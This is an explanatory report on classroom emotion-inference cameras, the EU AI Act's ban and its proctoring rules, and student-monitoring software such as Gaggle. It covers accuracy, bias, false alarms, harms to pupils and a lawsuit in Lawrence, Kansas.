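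Even those lower figures don't measure how well a person's face reveals that person's feelings, because the researchers compared each face with feelings reported by other people who had watched the same video. They had also told participants to use their faces expressively, which students in a lecture don't normally do. Cowen has a commercial interest in the subject, since he works for Hume AI, which develops software for analysing emotional expression.

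Still, the results suggest that a chart of the whole class could be much more informative than a label for each student. Cowen and colleagues give a formula for this. If one face captures a share *s* of the variation in the average expression, then the average of *N* faces captures:

share captured = 1 / (1 + (1 − s) / (N × s))

One American face captured 14.5%, so 30 faces would capture about 84%, and the correlation with the average feeling would rise from 0.26 to about 0.64. In Japan, where one face captured only 3.1%, the correlation would rise from 0.14 to about 0.56.

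The results would probably be worse in a real class, because these figures assume that everyone is reacting to the same thing, as people do when they watch a video of a funeral or a practical joke. In a lesson, one pupil may frown at an equation while another frowns at a text message. Averaging also can't correct an error that affects everyone, such as software mistaking concentration for confusion. But the benefit of averaging gives schools a good reason to reject emotional histories of individual pupils, even if they accept a class average.

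### Culture, skin tone, age and autism

Cowen and colleagues found that people in Japan and in Western countries made similar facial movements for similar feelings, but that many were much weaker in Japan. A model trained on one group did worse on the other until the researchers adjusted for this difference. The adjustment is easy when the software can be set for one country, but much harder in a class with students from several countries.

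*Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Cowen, Keltner and colleagues, 2021) found that the links between expressions and situations were 70% preserved across 12 world regions. The study used six million public videos from 144 countries, according to Google Research's *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe* (2021). The findings show that people tend to make certain faces in certain situations, but not what they felt.

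Barrett and colleagues describe cases where the same expression seems to mean different things in different cultures. People in the Trobriand Islands of Papua New Guinea, for example, see a threat in the wide-eyed, gasping face that Westerners associate with fear. The observers' culture also matters. In the 2024 study by Cowen and colleagues, people in the United States rated the faces, and English speakers in India supplied the labels for one of the neural networks.

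Face detection may fail more often for students with darker skin, as the Louisville study of exam proctoring showed, and an emotion system has no data on a student whose face isn't detected. Emotion labels can be biased too, as the researcher Lauren Rhue found in 2018 when she tested two commercial programs on photographs of professional basketball players. Face++ rated Black players as angrier than white players with similar smiles, and Microsoft's program rated Black players as more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous.

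None of the five recent tests reports results by skin tone. Wang and colleagues used only images of Asian students, and they warn that models trained on Asian students may do badly on Western ones.

There is even less evidence on children. The people in DAiSEE were mostly university students aged 18 to 30, according to *Human-in-the-Loop Annotation for Image-Based Engagement Estimation*. Barrett and colleagues describe a study that filmed families at home for four days. In situations likely to make the children angry, such as quarrels with siblings or a parent's refusal, they scowled only 16.2% of the time. They raised their voices 42% of the time and whined 21% of the time. A camera without a microphone would have missed most of these signs. However, the observers inferred the anger from the situation, so some of the children may not have been angry.

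Autistic students may be especially easy to misread. Dominic Trevisan and colleagues found in a 2018 meta-analysis that autistic people make facial expressions less often and for less time than others, and that their expressions look less typical to observers. An autistic pupil who is absorbed in a lesson could therefore look bored to both the software and the people who label its training data. Training the software to match those people's labels more closely would make this problem worse. DAiSEE has labels for emotion and gender, but no test of engagement software seems to report results for autistic students.

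### From the feeling to learning

Educational researchers divide engagement into three parts: behavioural (taking part and making an effort), emotional (how students react to the work) and cognitive (how deeply they think about it). Cameras are best at measuring behavioural engagement. A pupil who stares at the board while planning the weekend would look engaged, and one who looks out of the window while working through a proof would not.

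Chowdhury and Chowdhury cite earlier research that found emotional cues alone correlate only weakly with cognitive or behavioural engagement in group work. They don't give a figure, and the finding is second-hand, so it deserves less weight than the meta-analyses. But it is consistent with their choice to rely on movement and the whole scene.

Wang and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of students in mainland China in which positive emotions were associated with higher achievement and negative emotions with lower achievement. This association doesn't show that cheering up a bored student would raise their marks, since success also makes people happier.

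If a facial expression is related to learning only through a feeling, its correlation with learning is weaker than either the correlation between the expression and the feeling or the one between the feeling and learning. For example, if both of those correlations are 0.30, the correlation between the expression and learning is 0.30 × 0.30, or 0.09.

Confusion is the hardest case to interpret because it can be useful. Dong and colleagues describe it as an almost inevitable part of understanding a difficult text or solving a hard problem. A teacher who responds to an alert by immediately explaining the answer might remove the difficulty that was making the student think. The teacher would need to know whether the confusion is likely to pass, which a label on a screen doesn't show.

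### Tutoring software that responds to confusion

The case for emotion inference is strongest when a student works alone with a computer. A human tutor who notices that a student is stuck can slow down or give a hint, which ordinary teaching software can't do. Unlike a classroom camera, the software also has data on which question is on the screen and how the student answered the last one, so it can interpret a frown in context. If it is wrong, the student may only get an unnecessary hint.

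AutoTutor is a program that teaches through conversation. Sidney D'Mello, Art Graesser and colleagues built a version that detected boredom, confusion and frustration from the dialogue and the student's posture and face, and responded with encouragement. In an experiment published in 2010, students who knew little about the subject learned more from this version than from one that ignored emotions. Students who already knew more didn't get the same benefit.

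This is evidence that a tutoring program that responds to emotion can help some students learn. It is weaker evidence for cameras, because the program used several signals and also changed how it talked to students. Some of the benefit may have come from the encouragement, which a program could offer after several wrong answers without filming anyone. The experiment was also small and used university students and a specially built tutor, so we can learn little from it about a screen that shows a teacher the moods of 30 pupils.

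### Classroom products and what became of them

There is little evidence about the best-known classroom products. The cameras at Hangzhou No. 11 High School became famous in 2018, but there seems to be no published study of whether the pupils learned more or how often the system's labels were right. In 2019 China's education ministry said it would restrict facial recognition in schools. It is unclear whether the Hangzhou school still uses the system.

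4 Little Trees, the Hong Kong learning program, got further as a commercial product. Its maker, Find Solution AI, has said that pupils who learn with it do better in exams, but there doesn't seem to be an independent trial to support this. Even if the claim is true, the emotion software may not be the reason, because the program also gives pupils lessons and practice.

There is no clear sign that the tool from Intel and Classroom Technologies ever became a regular product. In 2022 Microsoft said it would remove emotion inference from its face-analysis service. Barrett and colleagues had singled out Microsoft's emotion software in 2019 because it presented certain expressions as universal signs of emotion.

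Researchers have continued to develop these systems. In *VAD-Net*, Huo and Ge (2025) propose rating students' emotions by pleasantness, energy and sense of control instead of giving them single labels. They trained their model on small greyscale images of faces from the web, rated by annotators, so the ratings still reflect how the faces looked to annotators rather than what the people felt. The Soroti system shows that a university could build an emotion monitor from a small, cheap computer and free software. EU law, however, has prohibited most emotion inference in education since February 2025.

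It is unclear how many such systems were running elsewhere in 2025 or 2026, because no count is available. Some schools may have one without having chosen it, if it comes as a feature of a larger product for online lessons or attendance.

No classroom system that infers emotion from video seems to have been shown to improve learning. The Soroti researchers list large studies of its effect on teaching as future work. A school could test the effect fairly simply by giving every class the same cameras and teaching software, showing the emotion data to only a random half of the teachers, and comparing pupils' test results at the end of the year. A third group of teachers could receive made-up emotion data. If their pupils improved as much as those whose teachers saw the real data, the benefit would come from reminding teachers to look up at the class.

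## The European ban on inferring students' emotions

The Soroti prototype, which labels students as engaged, bored, confused or frustrated, would be illegal in a lecture room in the European Union even if its labels were always correct. Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and education institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies to the companies that sell such systems and to the schools and universities that use them.

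The ban took effect on February 2, 2025. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton. Small and medium-sized companies face the lower of the two amounts, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million would risk at most €140,000. Each member state decides whether and how much to fine public bodies, so a state school might not face a fine.

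Two days after the ban took effect, the European Commission published guidelines with examples of what is and isn't banned. The guidelines aren't binding, according to the Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the ban authoritatively.

### What the ban covers

The analysis in Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* breaks the ban into conditions, all of which have to hold:

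1. Someone sells an AI system, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system infers emotions.
3. It does so from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a way of moving.
4. This happens in a workplace or an education institution.
5. The purpose is neither medical nor safety.

The Act's preamble lists happiness, anger, embarrassment and amusement among its examples of emotions. It doesn't mention boredom or confusion, but the list is open-ended. The Commission also treats attitudes as equivalent to emotions, so a vendor can't avoid the ban by calling an emotion an attitude. Pain and fatigue don't count because they are physical states. The boundary is awkward because software could lawfully report that a pupil with drooping eyelids is tired, but not that the pupil is bored.

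The AI Act defines biometric data more broadly than the GDPR does, without requiring that the data identify anyone. But its preamble links the two definitions, and if a court applied the narrower one, software that infers emotions from faces without identifying anyone could fall outside the ban. The Commission prefers the broader definition, which seems right, since the narrower one would exempt many of the systems the ban is meant to stop.

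"Education institution" covers every level and age group, as well as admissions. The Dutch data protection authority also includes distance learning. CMS's *EU Commission issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* lists emotion detection in an online language course as an example outside the ban, though the ban would presumably apply if a university required its students to take the course.

The exceptions for medical and safety reasons are narrow. The medical exception covers treatment and similar uses, but not general monitoring of stress or wellbeing. Safety means protecting life and health, not preventing fraud, so a university couldn't justify software that detects nervousness as exam security. One of the Commission's examples of emotion recognition is a system that infers from a student's voice or gestures that they are furious and about to become violent. A school might claim the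 safety exception for such a system, but it would have to show an explicit need, limit whom it monitors and for how long, and use the data for nothing else.

### Why the EU banned it

The preamble cites the weak scientific basis of emotion inference, which makes mistakes and discrimination more likely. It also cites the power that schools and employers have over the people they would monitor.

In *Teaching without emotions*, the data protection lawyer Mateusz Kupiec argues that the main reason for the ban is the imbalance of power between schools and students. He says even perfectly accurate software would worsen this imbalance by giving schools a form of surveillance that students can hardly contest. He therefore disagrees with some commentators, who worry that the ban would lose its justification if the technology became reliable.

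The structure of the law supports him. The Act generally permits emotion recognition outside workplaces and education, though it regulates it as high-risk. If unreliability were the only problem, it would make little sense to allow the same software in a shop. The ban also has no accuracy threshold, so EU lawmakers would have to amend the Act before schools could use even a more accurate product.

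### Borderline cases

The following examples come from the Commission's guidelines, as summarized by CMS and in EPALE's *Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices in Education*, Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses* and Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025).

| What the software does | Does the ban apply? | Reason |
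|---|---|---|
| Notes that a student is smiling | No | It records an expression without inferring a feeling |
| Concludes that the student is happy | Yes | It infers an emotion |
| Tracks eyes in an online exam to detect unauthorized material | No, if it infers no emotion | It measures where the student looks |
| Uses emotion recognition to assess students' interest and attention | Yes | The Commission reads "emotion" broadly |
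| Detects anxiety in an admission or certification test | Yes | Such tests are part of education |
| Infers emotions from written text | No | The text isn't biometric data |
| Detects emotions in a role-play exercise | No, if the results don't affect certification | It has no consequences for the student |

The Commission's example concerns attention inferred through emotion recognition, so it is unclear whether the ban covers software that measures attention in other ways. A program that only reports that a pupil faced the board for 70% of the lesson might be legal, but one that used this to label the pupil "bored" would not be. Chowdhury and Chowdhury's system, which rates a whole group's engagement from its movements, is more likely than most to fall outside the ban, because the Act's definition seems to cover individuals and not groups.

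A chart of the class's average mood would probably still be illegal if the software first inferred each pupil's emotion. The ban would then rule out even the use for which Cowen and colleagues' results are most encouraging.

Because the ban exempts text, a program like AutoTutor could lawfully infer frustration from what a student writes, but a school couldn't let it do so from the student's face. Typing rhythm might count as biometric data, since the Act's definition includes behavioural characteristics. The exemption also means the ban doesn't stop schools from scanning pupils' messages for signs of distress.

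### Inferring an intention to cheat

Lawyers disagree about whether the ban applies when a proctoring product uses a student's gaze to infer an intention to cheat, which is a mental state but not an emotion.

The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers "emotions or intentions", but the ban mentions only emotions. Future of Privacy Forum concludes that the ban seems to leave intentions out. The Dutch data protection authority includes them, as does Stevens & Bolton's reading of the Commission's guidelines. *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act and Its Implications for AI in Education*, a 2026 presentation by Limante, a legal officer at the Commission's AI Office, also gives both terms a wide meaning.

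Kupiec applies the ban to remote exams, and would include software that reports a "likely intent to glance off-screen". He writes that the ban's wording explicitly covers intentions, but the wording he quotes doesn't mention them. His better argument is about the ban's purpose, since a claim about students' intentions is as hard for them to contest as one about their feelings.

However, ordinary gaze flags are probably legal. The Commission expressly permits eye tracking that looks for unauthorized material, and the Act has separate rules for exam monitoring, which would apply to very little if the ban covered most such monitoring. A court would therefore probably accept a flag for looking away for eight seconds, and perhaps also a suspicion score based on such flags. The label "nervous" would be illegal, and a court could rule either way on "intends to cheat".

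### Exam monitoring as a high-risk use

The Act classifies AI for monitoring and detecting prohibited behaviour during tests as high-risk. Schools and universities may use such software if it meets a list of requirements. In May 2026 the European Commission published a draft of how it interprets this rule, titled *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The final version was due by the end of the year, according to *Draft high-risk guidelines* in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded.

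The draft covers exams that count towards a grade or other evaluation, whether students take them at home or on site and whether the software analyses them live or afterwards. Plagiarism checks on homework fall outside the rule. Software that looks for bullying in hallways and cafeterias also falls outside it, but can still be high-risk if it identifies people by their faces.

Vendors can't avoid the high-risk category by having a person make the final decision. The European Commission writes that human involvement "has no effect on the classification", so Proctorio's argument that it isn't an automated decision-making tool wouldn't keep it out of the category. A vendor can claim an exemption if its system only does a narrow procedural task, prepares for or improves on a person's work, or checks past decisions for unusual patterns. A system never qualifies if it does profiling, which means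 using personal data to evaluate things like someone's behaviour.

Two of the draft's examples of exempt systems are questionable. One is software that compares a student's face with their ID, which the draft exempts because a human proctor decides what to do about a mismatch. But Examplify doesn't let a student start if their face doesn't match, so the software can effectively make that decision. Elsewhere the draft treats connected components as one system if together they influence a decision about someone, so an ID check built into a proctoring product may not qualify for the exemption, though a separate one might.

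In the other example, a proctor who already suspects a student asks an AI system to confirm or deny the suspicion. The system analyses the student's keystrokes and mouse movements and reports that they are consistent with cheating. The Commission treats this as improving a completed human activity, but the proctor hasn't finished deciding, and the analysis closely resembles profiling. Duolingo's experiment with fake alerts suggests that such a report could easily influence the outcome.

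### What vendors and schools will have to do

Limante lists the main duties of providers (here usually the proctoring companies) and deployers (the schools and universities that use the software).

| Proctoring company | School or university |
|---|---|
| Manage risks and the quality of the data | Use the system correctly, with representative data |
| Meet requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Train staff and have people oversee the system |
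| Design the system so that people can oversee it | Keep logs |
| Keep documentation and logs | Inform affected people where required |
| Assess conformity with the Act, then monitor the product once it is on sale | Assess the effect on fundamental rights (some deployers, including public bodies) |
| Register the system in an EU database | Register its use, if the institution is public |

Companies will also have to declare their products' accuracy in the instructions for use. This could give universities figures that companies now rarely publish, but universities should still ask for the rate of false flags in ordinary exams. Companies carry out the conformity assessment for exam monitoring themselves, so a CE mark won't mean that an outsider has tested the product.

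*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) could help fill one of the largest gaps in the evidence. It extends to deployers a legal basis for processing sensitive data, such as ethnicity or disability, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Subject to strict safeguards, a university could use this legal basis to compare flag rates for students with and without disabilities.

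### The delay to December 2027

The high-risk rules for exam monitoring were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but now apply from December 2, 2027. The amendment that postponed them entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Lawmakers blamed late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

Many existing products will have even longer to comply. The rules cover a system already on the market before December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless, which should cover many state schools and universities. A private university could in principle keep using an old product indefinitely without these duties, although the GDPR would still apply. The ban on emotion inference also applies to older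 systems.

### Enforcement and rules elsewhere

A 2022 Hungarian case, from before the AI Act, suggests how a regulator might approach the ban. The country's data protection authority acted against Budapest Bank, which had used AI to analyse emotions in voice recordings of customers and employees. According to Future of Privacy Forum, the authority ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions and stressed that employees are vulnerable because of their subordinate position. The same argument would apply at least as strongly to pupils. The authority relied on the GDPR, so European regulators can also act against emotion inference without using the AI Act.

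In September 2023, New York State's education commissioner prohibited schools from buying or using facial recognition, after a state study found that the risks might outweigh the benefits. Schools may still decide locally whether to use other biometric technology, such as fingerprint readers. The order covers software that identifies people, so it probably doesn't cover a camera that estimates pupils' moods without identifying them. It also doesn't apply to universities, where most exam proctoring takes place.

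The AI Act doesn't generally ban schools from identifying pupils by their faces, but data protection law can prohibit it. In 2019 Sweden's data protection authority fined a school board in Skellefteå 200,000 kronor for using facial recognition to take attendance in a trial with 22 pupils. The school had asked for consent, but the authority rejected consent as a legal basis, as regulators have in proctoring cases.

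## Scanning what schoolchildren write for signs of danger

The EU's ban on emotion inference does not cover written text, and American schools scan a great deal of it. Text gives the software more evidence of a pupil's state of mind than a face does. But a pupil who types "I don't want to be here any more" may be complaining about a maths lesson or quoting a song, and the software has to distinguish such cases from real distress across millions of documents.

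### One sentence's route through Gaggle

Suppose a fifteen-year-old in a district that uses Gaggle types that sentence in a document on her school account on a Sunday night. Gaggle's *Student Trust and Privacy Center* describes what happens next.

1. Software scans the document, as it scans her school email, chats, calendar entries and attached pictures. It looks for keywords and phrases, and also uses machine learning.
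2. If the sentence triggers a flag, a company employee reads the surrounding text and decides whether it is a false alarm.
3. If it seems to show a mental-health problem, a threat or possible harm to a student, a second employee looks more carefully, assigns a category and decides how urgent it is.
4. If it is worrying but not urgent, the district's emergency contacts get an email. If someone seems to be in immediate danger, the reviewer phones them. The district chooses the contacts, who may be counsellors, principals or the superintendent.
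5. If three attempts to reach the contacts fail and a child's life appears to be in imminent danger, Gaggle asks the local police for a wellness check.

A leaflet from Gaggle (2023) lists the labels that reviewers use for web searches. A "curriculum-related search" needs no action, "questionable content" leads to an email, and a "possible student situation" leads to an immediate phone call. A pupil's search about suicide in *Romeo and Juliet* should therefore lead to no action.

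Gaggle has said it responds to the most serious cases in around 15 minutes. In a letter from Gaggle (2021) to US senators, a Denver schools official describes getting calls at 2 a.m. on a Saturday. Few school counsellors could offer overnight and weekend cover themselves.

Gaggle uses a separate scanner to check pictures for pornography. If a picture appears to show a child in a sexually explicit way, the company registers it with the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, as federal law requires. Gaggle tells the school that the picture exists but doesn't send it.

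This precaution keeps such images from circulating, but it makes mistakes hard to spot. In December 2023, principals in Lawrence, Kansas, called in dozens of art students over alleged nudity. The principals couldn't see the pictures, so they asked the students what might be in their files, according to The Budget, Lawrence High School's newspaper. The software had already removed the images from the students' accounts, and it took four months to get them back. One showed a girl in a tank top looking in a mirror, and another showed a fully clothed girl lying on a couch, according to *‘Unapologetically loud’* in The Pitch.

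The student journalists also found that Gaggle had scanned an essay belonging to a personal account after a friend edited it from a school account. Lawrence Public Schools' page for parents, *Gaggle Safety Management System*, said that Gaggle didn't monitor personal accounts.

Gaggle says in one answer that it doesn't monitor web browsers and in another that it monitors activity in Safari, Edge and Chrome. The second answer matches the company's description of its Web Activity Monitoring tool, which captures searches, forms, chats and even drafts the pupil never sends, as EFF's *Amicus Curiae Brief of Electronic Frontier Foundation in Support of Plaintiffs’ Opposition* (2025) points out.

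After 30 days, Gaggle deletes material that raised no concern. It keeps incidents until the student leaves the district, the contract ends or the district asks for deletion, so a joke flagged as an incident in ninth grade could stay on file until graduation.

### What other companies offer

Most districts don't use Gaggle, and other products work differently. In *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (2025), O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss coded how 14 companies described themselves on their websites in the first half of 2024.

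| What the company reports | Companies (of 14) |
|---|---|
| Scanning private communications such as email and documents | 12 |
| Monitoring searches and websites | 11 |
| Monitoring social media | 7 |
| Monitoring around the clock, outside school as well | 12 |
| Flagging with AI | 10 |
| A human review team | 6 |
| Crisis response by its own staff, who may call the police | 2 |

The four companies that don't mention AI still flag automatically, but don't say how. Only one company published its prices. One of the 14, Sergeant Laboratories, had almost nothing on its website and declined to tell the researchers more, so some of these counts may be slightly too low. The counts also reflect what companies advertise, which may differ from what districts switch on.

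Where the company has no review team, a counsellor or assistant principal has to sort the software's raw output, possibly at night.

*Beyond the Classroom*, a law-school blog post (Cai, 2026), reports criticism that Gaggle's low-paid contractors have to process hundreds of incidents an hour. At 200 an hour, a reviewer would have 18 seconds for each. Duolingo tested its exam proctors by planting fake alerts, but nobody seems to have published a similar test of how carefully company reviewers read children's messages.

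### False alarms in Lawrence and Vancouver

Vendors don't publish their false-alarm rates, so the evidence comes from districts whose records reporters obtained. The best of it is from Lawrence, where Gaggle sent more than 1,200 alerts in ten months and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them non-issues, according to an Associated Press analysis that Lurye describes. Homework set off more than 200 of the alerts, or roughly one in six. Natasha Torkzaban, then a student in the district, said the software flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

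These alerts had already passed Gaggle's human reviewers, who presumably threw out many of the software's flags, so the software alone must have been wrong more often. The result may also make the company look worse than it should, because a reviewer who can't talk to the pupil has good reason to pass on a doubtful message, and a school may call an alert a non-issue simply because the pupil turned out to be fine.

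In Vancouver, Washington, Gaggle issued alerts about nearly 2,200 pupils between October 2023 and October 2024, about 10% of the district's enrolment. Bryan and Lurye report that over 1,000 documents set off alerts about suicide, and almost 800 set off alerts about violent threats. Many alerts were serious, but others came from writing such as an essay on the importance of consent or a silly chat between friends. At the Vancouver School of Arts and Academics, about one in four pupils had an alert. Pupils at an arts school probably write more fiction and poetry, which would explain part of the difference.

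Gaggle's own figure sounds far lower, as the company says it alerted an adult about only 0.0036% of the items it checked in 2020–21. Both figures can be right, because pupils produce a huge number of items. If each pupil wrote or received 3,000 emails, documents and messages a year, a rate of 0.0036% would produce about one alert for every nine pupils.

Other districts have released numbers too, but they don't measure the same thing.

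| District | Period | Alerts | What else is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence, Kansas | Ten months | More than 1,200 | Almost two-thirds judged non-issues |
| Vancouver, Washington | One year | Nearly 2,200 pupils affected | No count of false alarms |
| Owasso, Oklahoma | 2023–24 school year | Close to 1,000 | 281 for suicide, 168 for harassment |
| Polk County, Florida | Four years | Nearly 500 | 72 involuntary hospitalizations |

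Polk County, Florida, has more than 100,000 students, so its figure is little more than one alert a year for every 1,000 students. In Vancouver, about 100 in every 1,000 students had an alert. Differences in student behaviour are unlikely to explain such a large gap. The Polk figure counts alerts that reached the district's school safety programme, and probably leaves out many that went to individual schools.

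### Cases the software misses

All these records count alerts, so none of them shows how many pupils in danger wrote something that the software missed. Researchers who wrote a RAND report on this software said in TIME that no studies had examined either its false alarms or its missed cases.

Smith's *School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit* reports that Gaggle failed to detect test messages about self-harm sent by student journalists in Lawrence. A few tests by students looking for flaws can't show how often Gaggle misses self-harm messages, but they do show that it can miss cases that look obvious.

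A district could learn more by working backwards from cases where a pupil went to hospital after self-harm. With the family's permission, staff could check whether the pupil had written about it on a school account and whether the software had raised an alert. The district would learn nothing about pupils who kept their distress off school accounts, which may be most of them. A counsellor in Vancouver told Bryan and Lurye that Gaggle is good at catching suicide and self-harm, but that students "find a workaround once they know they are getting flagged".

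### Whether monitoring prevents suicides

RAND, an American research institute, reviewed the evidence in 2023 and interviewed school staff, parents and others. Its report, republished as *Artificial Intelligence-Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk* (2024), found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks. According to K-12 Dive, the researchers thought the software could be one useful way to prevent suicide, and advised districts to consult their communities and tell families about the software. The evidence still seems scant. In 2025, O'Daffer and colleagues found little research on whether the software works, and Cai reached much the same conclusion in 2026.

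Schools do have convincing accounts of individual children. In the Highline district near Seattle, a middle-school pupil who may have been a victim of trafficking wrote messages on a school account because the pupil knew staff would read them. The former superintendent called it the student's way of asking for help. The Vancouver counsellor said that families often don't know their child is struggling until an alert arrives, and that the district contacts parents immediately in about half of cases. A spokeswoman in Lawrence told The Pitch that Gaggle had let administrators intervene in 31 situations where someone might have come to harm.

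If a pupil writes a suicide note on a school laptop and a counsellor reaches her that evening, the software has probably done some good. But nobody knows how many such pupils would have got help anyway, for example from a friend who saw the same message.

Gaggle's larger claims deserve less trust. The company says its alerts in 2020–21 helped save the lives of 1,408 students who were planning or attempting suicide. Roughly 7 in 100,000 Americans aged 10 to 19 die by suicide each year, which would mean about 400 deaths among Gaggle's 6 million pupils. Gaggle could have prevented 1,408 deaths only if, without the alerts, its pupils would have been several times as likely to die by suicide as others their age. The company has probably counted every serious alert as a life saved, although most people who think about suicide, and most who attempt it, survive.

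An alert also helps only if someone can respond well. Benjamin Boudreaux, a co-author of the RAND report, told Bryan and Lurye that more alerts won't improve suicide prevention in a school that doesn't have enough counsellors. In Owasso, where the software produced 168 harassment alerts in 2023–24, a nonbinary teenager named Nex Benedict died by suicide in 2024 after relentless bullying. Federal investigators later found that the district had responded with "deliberate indifference" to some families' reports of sexual harassment, which it could have acted on without better detection.

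Vancouver's contract cost $328,036 for three years, or about $5 per pupil a year. The same money would pay for roughly one extra counsellor. It isn't obvious that the counsellor would be a better use of the money, because one person would have to serve some 22,000 pupils and wouldn't be available at night.

Researchers could test the software by letting a large group of districts adopt it in random order and comparing hospital visits for self-harm between districts that had it and those still waiting. Deaths would be too rare to compare unless the study covered very many pupils. A second group of districts could spend the same amount on counselling.

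### Arrests, hospital stays and secrets

Students can face severe consequences when the software flags a threat, even if they didn't mean it. After police arrested the 13-year-old in Tennessee over her joke about Mexicans, a court confined her to her home for eight weeks. It also made her see a psychologist for an evaluation and attend an alternative school for 20 days. Two years later, her mother said the girl was still terrified of meeting the officers who had arrested her.

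Monitoring software may flag words even after a student deletes them. A student at a West Palm Beach arts school that was piloting a rival product, Lightspeed Alert, told Lurye she had heard of two pupils who typed something threatening about a teacher and then deleted it. The software caught it, and "they were taken away like five minutes later", she said. Defenders of the software would say it worked as intended, but that is hard to judge without knowing what the two pupils wrote.

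The 72 hospitalizations in Polk County are also ambiguous. They followed about one in seven of the safety programme's alerts and were made under Florida's Baker Act, which lets the authorities require a mental-health evaluation of someone who may be a danger to themselves or others. Some of those children may be alive because they were hospitalized. But Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, said a very high number of children remember an involuntary examination as traumatic and damaging. The district hasn't published what happened to the children afterwards.

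Schools can also harm pupils just by learning something private about them. In screenshots that Bryan and Lurye saw, at least six Vancouver pupils had written about being gay or transgender, which potentially outed them to school officials. In Durham, North Carolina, an alert about self-harm led to a pupil being outed to their family, who weren't supportive. Another Durham pupil had written something private for an assignment that the teacher had promised to keep confidential, not knowing that the school was piloting Gaggle. Most staff in Durham found the software helpful, but the school board voted in 2023 to stop using it.

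LGBTQ+ pupils are more likely than their classmates to suffer from depression and suicidal thoughts, and to look for support online. An alert may therefore help or harm them more than other pupils, depending on how carefully staff respond. Schools could remove some of the risk by barring staff from telling parents about a pupil's sexuality or gender when they call about self-harm, though the staff would still know.

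The collected material is itself a risk. Bryan and Lurye got access to almost 3,500 sensitive student documents, which included pupils' names, because Vancouver answered a records request by sending them links to screenshots that had no password. Gaggle has since changed its system to require a Gaggle account to open a screenshot after 72 hours. Until then, the links still work without a login so that a contact can read an alert on their phone at night.

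### What pupils stop writing

People who are or may be watched sometimes hold back lawful speech, which lawyers call a chilling effect. When Zoe Reiland, a student in Owasso, found out about Gaggle, she stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, including questions about her period. "I was too scared to be curious," she told Bryan and Lurye. Lawrence students ask each other "Will this get Gaggled?" before they write something, according to a Washington Post story in the AI Incident Database. Administrators there questioned one pupil after they wrote that they were "gonna die" because they had run a fitness test in Crocs.

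Cai cites research in which over half of monitored students said they don't share their true thoughts online. It is hard to say how much of this reticence is due to monitoring, because plenty of teenagers would keep their true thoughts off a school account anyway, and hide them from classmates too. A better study would ask pupils the same questions before and after their district starts monitoring, and compare their answers with those of pupils in a district that doesn't, but no such study seems to exist.

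Schools want pupils to hold back to some extent. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, argues that school computers aren't the place for "open free expression", since the school will be liable if a pupil makes a threat on one. A pupil loses little by thinking twice before sending a cruel message, but she loses a lot if she stops searching for information about her own body or decides not to email a teacher about feeling suicidal.

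That last kind of silence would also defeat the purpose of the software. If troubled pupils learn to write elsewhere, alerts will fall and the district may think its pupils are doing better. The Highline pupil, by contrast, used the monitoring to reach an adult. Which reaction is more common probably depends on what pupils have seen happen to classmates who set off an alert.

Both EFF and O'Daffer and colleagues point out that poorer pupils end up more closely monitored, because those whose only computer comes from the school can't move their private life to their own laptop and phone as easily as other pupils can.

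### The lawsuit in Lawrence

In August 2025 nine current and former students, several of whom had worked on school newspapers, sued the Lawrence school district in federal court. They say that scanning every pupil's files without any suspicion of wrongdoing violates the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches, and that the software, Gaggle, interferes with free speech and the student press, which the First Amendment protects. They also allege that Gaggle often stopped pupils' requests for help before they reached a teacher or counsellor, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district sued in federal court*. They want damages and a permanent end to the monitoring.

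The dispute began before the suit, after the district signed a three-year, $162,000 contract for Gaggle in 2023. Editors of The Budget objected that administrators could see notes and drafts for stories about them, and in April 2024 the district agreed to exempt the journalists. The plaintiffs say it never did. The court's *Memorandum and Order* (2025) records that in mid-August 2025 they asked for an emergency order, claiming that the school had forbidden The Budget to report on the case. The principal later declared that student journalists were free to report on whatever they liked, and the judge treated that issue as resolved.

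That autumn the district asked the court to dismiss part of the case because it no longer used Gaggle. It didn't mention that it had replaced Gaggle with ManagedMethods, a similar product. The superintendent told The Lawrence Times that the switch would save about $35,000 a year (*Lawrence schools no longer using Gaggle*). ManagedMethods appears to have no human reviewers. If so, the district's staff now have to catch the false alarms that Gaggle's reviewers used to remove, and the figure of almost two-thirds is weak evidence of how the new software performs.

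Judge Kathryn Vratil rejected the district's argument in April 2026, writing that apart from changing vendors, the defendants "have not ceased or altered their challenged behavior". The First and Fourth Amendment claims against the district will proceed, according to The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school district must answer record requests from plaintiffs*. Vratil removed the school board and two administrators as defendants. She also dismissed graduated students' requests for an order against the monitoring, since it no longer affects them. This is a practical problem for any such suit, because a pupil who sues in eleventh grade may well graduate before the trial.

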